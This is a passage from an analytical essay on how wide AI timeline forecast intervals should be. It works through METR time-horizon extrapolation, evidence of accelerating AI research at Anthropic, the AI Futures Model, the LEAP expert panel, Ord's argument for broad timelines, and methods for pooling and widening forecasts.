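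This record is weaker evidence about the authors' intervals than it might seem, because a scenario is a single path with no range around it. Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They added detail knowing that it made the story less likely to be right. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they also objected to press reports that compared their old most likely date with their new medians. When a forecast has a long late tail, its most likely date comes before its median, so that comparison exaggerates how far their forecasts moved. For the same reason, events should usually run slower than a scenario set at the most likely date, even if the full forecast is calibrated.

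Self-grading is less reliable than grading by someone else, although the forecasters did publish a spreadsheet of their predictions and results. They also changed what they forecast. Before mid-2026, some of them allowed for governments slowing AI down and others did not. Since then, all their dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government does slow it down, a late arrival won't count against those intervals, and a reader who wants a forecast of what will happen has to add the chance of a slowdown.

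### One surprise or many

The tournament's four failures on AI questions are overlapping evidence, because language models improved quickly at all four tasks for largely the same reasons. If the correlation between the results was 0.8, the formula for effective sample size implies that the four questions provide as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

Correlation can't fully explain the superforecasters' result. The chance that four events all happen can't be greater than the chance of the least likely one, however closely they are linked, so the superforecasters' own probabilities implied at most a 2.3% chance of this outcome. But the Olympiad question was one of 38, and a calibrated forecaster answering 38 independent questions would expect roughly one result that improbably high. The tournament is moderate evidence that the superforecasters were too sure AI would progress slowly, and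 weaker evidence that the experts were.

A similar caution applies to the mathematics milestone, which stands out because it was the most extreme of 39 tasks. Even if the researchers' intervals had been calibrated, about four of those tasks would have arrived before their 10% dates. If the mathematics task had a median of 27 years and the same chance of arriving each year, its 10% date would be about four years after the survey, so an arrival after three years would be only a modest miss. The ranking was badly wrong, however, because the researchers expected this task to come after every other one, including installing the wiring in a house.

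That error matters for transformative AI, which probably needs many abilities. If it needs all of them, it will arrive only when the last one does, and early success in mathematics brings the date forward only if mathematics would have been the bottleneck. The researchers of 2023 would have said that mathematics was the bottleneck. The slower progress in robotics suggests that the last ability could be one that looks easy, and nobody has shown that they can identify it in advance. A forecast interval should therefore start earlier than expert opinion about the hardest tasks would suggest, but it should not end earlier.

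The failed early predictions and *AI 2027* put advances in AI too early, while the tournament and the mathematics forecasts put them too late. These errors support widening forecast intervals at both ends, but they come from a few shared surprises and mostly concern forecasts less than ten years ahead, so they don't establish how much wider the intervals should be.

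## How an uncertain trend becomes an interval of dates

Many AI forecasters pick a level of ability and estimate the year AI will reach it, whereas someone forecasting the price of solar panels in 2030 starts with the year and estimates the price. The calculation is short, but modest disagreements about its inputs can shift the answer by years, and they shift the late end of the interval further than the early end.

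A common starting point is METR's time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

Suppose the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months. After t months it will be

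H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

If the milestone needs a horizon of H\*, setting H(t) equal to H\* gives the waiting time:

T = D × log₂(H\*/H₀)

The logarithm counts how many doublings are still needed, and D is how long each one takes. Suppose the present horizon is 10 hours. One forecaster thinks a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would be enough. Another thinks AI needs 10,240 hours, or about five years of work.

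| Doubling time | 160 hours needed (4 doublings) | 10,240 hours needed (10 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16 months | 40 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | 80 months |

Two people who agree completely about what AI can do today can therefore expect the milestone in 16 months or in 80.

### With METR's latest measurements

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, 160 hours is two doublings away and 10,240 hours is eight. METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, given in *METR Time Horizons*, can serve as the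 slow case.

| Doubling time | 160 hours needed | 10,240 hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months (June 2027) | 29 months (April 2029) |
| 7 months | 14 months (January 2028) | 56 months (July 2031) |

The starting level is uncertain. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the current rate. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take on them. Until the November update, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

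In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% quantile of 15 hours and an 80% quantile of 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. The November figure of about a working week is right at her 80% quantile, so her forecast wasn't clearly wrong.

### Which input matters most

The range from 7 to 56 months is too wide to be an 80% interval, for the same reason as Norway's high and low population projections. It pairs the fastest growth with the lowest threshold, and the slowest growth with the highest one. Suppose instead that a forecaster has an 80% interval of 3.6 to 7 months for the doubling time and another of 2 to 8 for the number of doublings. Suppose also that the two are unrelated and that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Since T is their product,

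Var(ln T) = Var(ln D) + Var(ln n)

where n is the number of doublings. The median wait comes out at 20 months and the 80% interval runs from 9 to 43 months, or from about September 2027 to July 2030. The number of doublings accounts for 81% of the variance and the doubling time for only 19%.

In the illustration that started from 10 hours, the number of doublings accounts for 64% by the same calculation. Its share is larger because AI starts closer to the threshold. A disagreement of six doublings matters more when the estimates are two and eight than when they are four and ten.

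Measuring human completion times more accurately would narrow the interval only a little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in these times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but this is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months. If the forecaster measures the threshold on the same scale, the error affects H\* and H₀ equally and cancels out.

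The choice of tasks has mattered more for the doubling time. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over eight doublings, that is a difference of about five months, still much less than the 22 months between the two thresholds at the current rate.

The interval of dates has a long late tail because the time to a milestone is the number of doublings remaining divided by the number per year. Suppose eight doublings remain, and a forecaster expects two a year with an 80% interval of one to three. At three doublings a year, the milestone arrives in 2.7 years, at two in 4 years and at one in 8 years. The growth interval is symmetrical, yet the late end of the date interval is three times as far from the median as the early end. At half a doubling a year, the milestone would take 16 years, and if growth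 stops too soon, it never arrives.

### When growth speeds up or slows down

So far every doubling has taken equally long. If AI speeds up AI research, each could take less time than the last. Let D be the length of the next doubling and r the ratio of each doubling's length to the one before it. Then n doublings take

T = D × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the shape of the curve has little effect on when a nearby threshold is reached but a large effect on when a distant one is reached.

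| Length of each doubling | 2 doublings | 8 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | 6.8 months | 20 months |
| Constant | 7.2 months | 29 months |
| 10% longer than the last | 7.6 months | 41 months |

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, even infinitely many doublings take only 36 months in total. A forecaster who assumes such a curve will get an early, narrow interval almost regardless of the threshold. The assumption therefore needs support from evidence other than the forecast it produces.

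Past data can't settle the shape of the trend. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, steady exponential growth fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. But a curve that will later level off also looks exponential early on, and METR notes that tiny differences in the data would then imply very different ceilings. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a period of fast growth in the horizon may partly reflect which tasks the models were passing at the time.

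People who expect a slowdown usually cite limits on computing power. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The 3.6-month doubling time in November still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not shown up by then. If growth falls back to threefold after one more year, eight doublings will take 47 months instead of 29.

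Slow adoption adds a delay after AI crosses the capability threshold. This delay doesn't matter for a milestone defined by ability, but it can account for most of the interval's width when the milestone requires employers to change what they do, as the full automation of remote work does. If adoption could take anywhere from 1 to 15 years, two years of uncertainty about when AI becomes capable adds little to the width. The delay can't be negative, so it extends the interval mainly on the late side.

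### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that AI is already changing the slope. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

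A milestone four years away at the old pace would be 37 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 24 months away at twice the pace and 16 months away at three times. Halving the 3.6-month doubling time as well would count much of the acceleration twice, because that figure comes from recent models.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The 95% interval therefore leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of method and data, which is about as large as the uncertainty it includes.

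Forecasters also have to distinguish a faster slope from a single jump, which brings the date forward once without changing the pace afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. That would put the four-year milestone 29 months away, compared with 25 months for a slope 1.9 times the old one, so the choice between them moves the date by only about four months.

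METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. If AI is the cause, better AI should raise the pace again. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

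Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. That progress comes from more training compute and better software. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

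Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easier ones. Cotra's rough guess is that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, though people may misjudge how much AI helps them. Her calculation supports a fast forecast because it implies that AI already contributes a great deal to research. It also shows how compute slows the feedback, since a tenfold gain in labour only doubles overall progress. If the help from AI stopped increasing, progress would slow again.

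In a pilot survey in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely a larger acceleration was, with progress running at three times its 2018–2024 pace for some two-year period before 2029. METR reports a median probability of 20% among eight experts and 8% among ten superforecasters. A year of progress at roughly twice a more recent pace makes this larger acceleration more likely but not certain.

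### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project combines these pieces in a simulation that tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by improvements in software efficiency. The inputs include growth in compute and in human research staff, how much AI speeds up coding, and AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try. The simulation draws values for the inputs from the forecaster's distributions and produces one future for each draw. In every simulated future, better AI adds to research labour, which improves software and leads to better AI.

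The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI worth more to a company than all its human software engineers. Until August 2026, the model used METR's time horizon to estimate when it would arrive. Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The AI Futures Project also reports that in April he shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

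*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that it was unclear which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. The forecasters therefore added two other methods and gave each of the three a weight. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, which leads to the same kind of formula:

T = D × log₂((U\* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

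Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift U₀ of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift U\* of 20. These values give 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of about May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds less than four months. The present uplift matters far more. The wait is 44 months if the present uplift is 1.04, which he considered roughly a lower bound, and 13 months if it is 4, the average that Anthropic employees reported in an April survey. The new method has a clearer threshold than the time-horizon method but a much less certain starting point.

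The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company as its models improve. Revenue is easy to measure but can mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Much of that acceleration comes from the rising share of Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. This effect will end once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

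In August, the model's forecast for Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, put the chance of an automated coder at about 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Its 80% interval therefore ended around 2035, but METR's assessment of Anthropic soon led the group to forecast much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the earliest of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

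They then estimated when a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather use only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
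| Growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The dates, which range from February 2027 to mid-2028, are central estimates, each with its own uncertainty, and most of the methods rely on data from the same company, so the range shouldn't be read as a forecast interval.

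#### Does the trend apply to real work?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts overstate what AI can do outside tests. He compares METR-style estimates with data OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. For the same models, the METR-style 80% horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best models in September at 26.7 hours on the METR scale, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure (making OpenAI's about 12 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

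A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real-work horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, this would delay the date by 18 months. If they doubled more slowly, the delay would be much longer, so the disagreement about the slope matters more, though it rests on only a few months of data. The gap in level could also shrink on a fair comparison, because people don't always succeed at messy work either. The horizon that AI needs to replace them may also be lower on a real-work scale. Naam responds to several other objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied and that some of the logged tasks may have been impossible.

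METR's own results partly support Naam's criticism. The November update included tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The AI Futures Project had already answered part of the criticism in August by reducing its reliance on time horizons. Coding uplift is closer to real work, since it concerns what programmers get done. But the figures come largely from employees' impressions, and a model anchored to them can still be wrong about tasks that need judgement.

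### When the date passes and nothing has happened

When time passes without the event, the ends of the interval move later along with the median. Let F(x) be the original probability of arrival by date x. If nothing has happened by date t, the new probability is

(F(x) − F(t))/(1 − F(t))

for any later x. Suppose 27% of the probability lay before 2029 and the milestone hasn't arrived by then. The remaining 73% becomes the whole distribution. Half of 73% is 36.5%, so the new median is the old 63.5% quantile. The new 80% interval runs from the old 34.3% quantile to the old 92.7% quantile.

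For example, a forecast made at the start of 2027 might follow a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time, with a median arrival date at the start of 2031 and a 27% chance of arrival before 2029.

| Forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at the start of 2027 | December 2027 | January 2031 | January 2044 |
| At the start of 2029, with no arrival | July 2029 | November 2032 | September 2047 |

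After two years, the median wait has fallen only from 4 years to 3.9, and the interval has widened by about two years. The original forecast implies these changes, so keeping the old date would be an error, though critics may accuse the forecaster of moving the date whenever it comes close.

In a simulation, the forecaster can make the same revision by deleting every run in which the event has already happened. The remaining runs have longer doubling times and higher thresholds, so the forecaster should also revise the estimates of those inputs. By 2029, however, the forecaster will have two more years of measurements, which will usually be more informative than the event's absence. If the horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months without the event happening, the threshold must be higher than many people thought. If growth has slowed, the assumed doubling time was too short, and the remaining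 wait could be much longer.

### When the model itself is wrong

A simulated interval covers only the uncertainty that forecasters put into the inputs. It depends on the equations being right and on nothing important being left out. Running more simulations makes the quantiles more precise but doesn't correct the equations or add missing factors.

In August, Halstead allowed for the problem by lowering the model's chance of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. One way to get the same numbers is to give the model a weight of 80% and give the other 20% to slower futures, in which the chance of arrival is 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. For 2035, that gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. A one-in-five chance that the model is wrong therefore moves the late end of the 80% interval from about 2035 to a later date.

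Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar answers. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, since he chose the inputs for all three and the methods share much of the same model. The forecasters say they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

Then progress came earlier than Lifland and colleagues had expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt also underestimated it, having expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. One response was to keep only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which produced the February 2027 date in the table. But if a model gave an event less than a 4% chance, the few simulations that contain it may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error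 in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

The speed-up should also reduce confidence in the model. Suppose a forecaster had assigned a weight of 80% to this model, under which the speed-up had a 4% chance, and 20% to another, under which it had a 30% chance. If METR's estimate is right, the first model's weight falls to 0.032/(0.032 + 0.06), or about 35%. In the second model, AI might speed up testable research early but take much longer to acquire the judgement that the milestone needs. A forecaster who took that possibility seriously would respond to METR's report by making the early end of the interval earlier and the late end later.

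## How wide AI timeline intervals are now, and how wide they should be

In 2026, people forecasting advanced AI gave ranges from a few years to about a century wide. The narrowest ranges may need widening even if the widest do not, so it helps to compare the published forecasts and the milestone each one predicts.

Ord gives two full intervals in his essay for Forethought, his own and Kokotajlo's. Another wide forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts who answer precise questions about AI every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel gave its dates for AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

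Two co-founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 article in The Free Press Journal, reports that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years. Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance to "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, as reported in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

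| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI that matches the top experts at nearly every cognitive task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% by a date after 2050 |
| Ord, March | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2038, 90% by 2126 |
| LEAP experts, April–May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |
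| Hassabis, October | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Expected in 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November | The same as Kokotajlo's | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

Kokotajlo's interval is out of date. He gave it before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, and he contributed to the November figure of 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues published. In August, he himself put the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 at 23%, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

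The late end of his interval may have moved less than his median. His earlier distribution put 28% on the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and 24% on dates after January 2037, so a third of the probability after January 2029 fell after January 2037. By late November he gave more than 50% to AI surpassing every human expert before 2029. If he now gives 55%, and a third of the remaining probability still falls after January 2037, he has 15% on those dates. On the same assumption, his 80% interval would end before January 2037 only if he put more than 70% on dates before January 2029.

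### The expert panel

LEAP's test for AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The experts' median quartiles for the date, assuming this happens, were 2039, 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

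The quartiles apply only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, so each has to be multiplied by 80%:

0.80 × 25% = 20% by 2039

0.80 × 50% = 40% by 2050

0.80 × 75% = 60% by 2065

A reader who takes "median 2050" as the even-odds date is therefore several years too early. The unconditional median is the 62.5% quantile of the conditional forecast, since 0.80 × 62.5% is 50%. A straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts it at about 2057. The 80% interval has no upper end this century, because the probability reaches only 80% by 2100.

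Multiplying medians is an approximation, because the expert with the median probability may not have the median date. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 50%, 80% and 95%. They put the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it comes this century, at 50%, 10% and 90% respectively. The two medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 8% and about 86%, with a median of 25%.

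The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI will exist. LEAP is a three-year survey, so nobody is likely to hold that vote in 2050. Readers found a mistake about a similarly framed question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected it.

Different definitions can't explain most of the gap between the panel and Kokotajlo. His milestone requires AI to match the best experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat 90% of professionals. The panel's extra conditions on price and agreement could add some years, but they are very unlikely to add two decades.

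Even within the panel, the forecasts depend heavily on the milestone. The experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 24% chance to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. Together, they gave a 35% chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture's by 2040, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a mean and the second comes from medians. But they suggest that many of the experts think AI could transform the world before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI, so the panel's dates for AGI are probably later than its dates for transformative AI would be.

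#### How the panel's short-range forecast has fared

LEAP also asked experts to forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching the median forecast would then take only about a seventh of a doubling in nearly eight months.

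Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would take 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. That is METR's older growth rate, and progress since 2024 had already been faster. Starting from 3.1 hours in May, even the older rate would give 6.7 hours by the end of the year, and a doubling every 3.6 months would give about 14. Naam's estimate for the best models in September is higher still, at 26.7 hours.

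The experts' forecast for an 8-hour horizon was even worse. Their median date was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If Naam's figure is right to within a factor of three, models passed 8 hours within about five months of the survey's opening. The experts had expected a wait of around four years, about nine times as long.

A calibrated panel's median is too low as often as it is too high, so this miss alone doesn't prove that the experts' intervals were too narrow. But an interval would have to reach down to five months to include this result, and few people with a median of four years are likely to have gone that low.

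The panel could greatly underestimate progress on software tests and still be right about AGI, because an AI that must outperform professionals in every occupation has to do so even in the fields where AI progresses most slowly. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Closing a gap of one order of magnitude takes 3.3 doublings, or a year at the current pace. The short-range forecasting record is therefore a better reason to move the early end of the panel's interval than the late end.

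### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a broad distribution, because informed people disagree so much. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could come by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. Ord gives Erdil's median for automating remote work as 2045. He argues that when equals disagree, the other side sees the matter more clearly half the time. Anyone with a narrow range around one of these dates must think that very unlikely.

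He also argues from the forecasters' own uncertainty. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three distributions had a peak followed by a long tail, and they overlapped a lot. Epoch AI collected leading estimates that year, and every 80% interval in the collection was at least 50 years wide.

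Large revisions to forecasts also suggest that intervals should be wide. Over about five years, the average forecast on Metaculus went from AGI in about 50 years to AGI in about 5. This moved the predicted date about 40 years earlier, even though many of the forecasters were following the subject closely.

#### Are they forecasting the same thing?

One reply is that some of this disagreement is only about definitions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six dates that people may have in mind, including when AI gains some ability, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Ord's own examples of a transformative threshold include AI that could take over from humanity and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. These could come years apart, so combining forecasts of them produces a wide range even if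 everyone agrees about the future.

Patel's debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil partly tests this reply, because he reports both men's probabilities for the same event. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance, and Erdil about 20%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. They agreed that this difference wasn't huge, although their medians for their usual milestones are more than ten years apart. Erdil's figure also means that his 80% interval for this event has to start before 2029. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from comparing different events, but the two still differ by about 30 percentage points on the same one.

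#### Does someone know better?

Ord's argument from disagreement also assumes that the experts are about equally well informed. Employees of AI companies can see unreleased models, and METR's staff saw internal data at Anthropic that the company then redacted. An outsider who weights everyone equally may give too little weight to the people with the best evidence.

That evidence didn't settle the matter even for those who saw it. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Giving the better-informed person more weight also changes the answer only modestly. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50%, weighting him and Erdil equally gives a 35% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and weighting him three times as heavily as Erdil gives 42.5%.

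It is also unclear whom to trust more. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to long-range views, so a good recent record is a weak reason to ignore everyone else. People inside AI companies have better evidence about the next year or two than about how quickly employers will adopt AI or whether governments will intervene, so an outsider could reasonably give their views more weight at the early end of the interval than at the late end.

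#### Acting on the early dates

Someone can accept Ord's whole distribution and still plan mainly for early arrival. If AI comes soon, few people will have prepared, and the world will still look much as it does today, which makes plans easier to design. An hour of work could therefore do more good than if AI comes later.

Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. Suppose one project helps only if it comes within five years, and another helps only if it comes later. The first project is better if the good it would do is more than four times the good the second would do, since 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. If the chance of early arrival were 50%, the first project would be better if it would do any more good than the second.

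Ord accepts part of this, and wants governments and academics to do more to hedge against early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI risks may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on early arrival. By his numbers, a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could plausibly take over AI research in 2027, also rejects any plan that fails if that doesn't happen. This reply to Ord is about how to act on a forecast and gives no reason to publish a narrower one.

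### Pooling several forecasters

Ord suggests that a reader could do a lot worse than to combine the three 2023 forecasts into one. The usual way is to average, for each date, the probability that each forecaster gives to arrival by then:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + …

The weights w add up to 1. The variance of the combined forecast is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement always adds width.

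Two hypothetical forecasters have distributions that are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The first has a median of 3 years and an 80% interval of 1–9 years. The second has a median of 15 years and an 80% interval of 5–45 years.

| Forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1 year | 3 years | 9 years |
| Second forecaster | 5 years | 15 years | 45 years |
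| Probabilities averaged | 1.4 years | 6.7 years | 31 years |
| Quantiles averaged on the logarithmic scale | 2.2 years | 6.7 years | 20 years |

The late end of each person's interval is 9 times the early end. Averaging their probabilities raises that ratio to about 22, while averaging their quantiles leaves it at 9. Averaging quantiles gives the uncertainty of a typical forecaster and leaves out disagreement between forecasters. LEAP's median quartiles have the same limitation, so the panel's combined probabilities could well give a wider range than those quartiles do.

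Pooling forecasts that agree widens the interval only slightly. In August, the AI Futures Project combined three methods of estimating when an automated coder will arrive, and all three gave similar forecasts.

Pooling can also make a range too wide. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent quantities, each following the same bell curve, and two forecasters each know a different one. Both forecasters are calibrated, but an 80% interval from their averaged probabilities would contain the outcome about 96% of the time, because averaging turns the difference in their evidence into extra uncertainty, when combining the evidence would reduce it. Some of the disagreement about AI dates surely comes from people having different evidence. Pooling is easier to justify when the individual ranges are too narrow, since the extra width then offsets the forecasters' overconfidence.

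### Widening a single forecast

An inflation factor corrects one person's range directly, but applying it in years can put the early end of the range in the past. If a forecaster has a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 2–10 years, a factor of 2 doubles the distance from the median to each end and gives 0–16 years. Any larger factor makes the early end negative.

Widening the range on a logarithmic scale avoids this. With median m and factor k,

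new end = m × (old end / m)ᵏ

The median is 4 years. The early end of the range, 2 years, is the median divided by 2, and the late end, 10 years, is the median multiplied by 2.5. Widening the range by a factor of 2 squares both the 2 and the 2.5, so the new range runs from 4/4 to 4 × 6.25, or 1 to 25 years. The table applies factors from the records described earlier. The two finance factors are the historical range divided by the executives' average range.

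| Factor | Record behind it | New range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Finance executives, ten-year share returns | 1.6–13 years |
| 2 | About right for measurements of physical constants | 1–25 years |
| 2.9 | Finance executives, one-year share returns | 6 months–57 years |
| 3.3 | Country populations, for an 80% interval | 5 months–82 years |
| 4.1 | Country populations, for a 95% interval | 3 months–171 years |

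The choice of record matters more than anything in the forecast itself. The same person's late end could be 2040 or nearly 2200.

The population factor is a poor fit for AI timelines. The value of 4.1 is for 95% intervals, so anyone who applies it to an 80% interval is overcorrecting. It also rests on a guess about what probability the UN meant its ranges to have, whereas AI forecasters who publish 10% and 90% quantiles state the probability explicitly. Finally, the factor measures errors in population size on a fixed date, and there is no obvious reason why errors in the logarithm of a waiting time should be as large.

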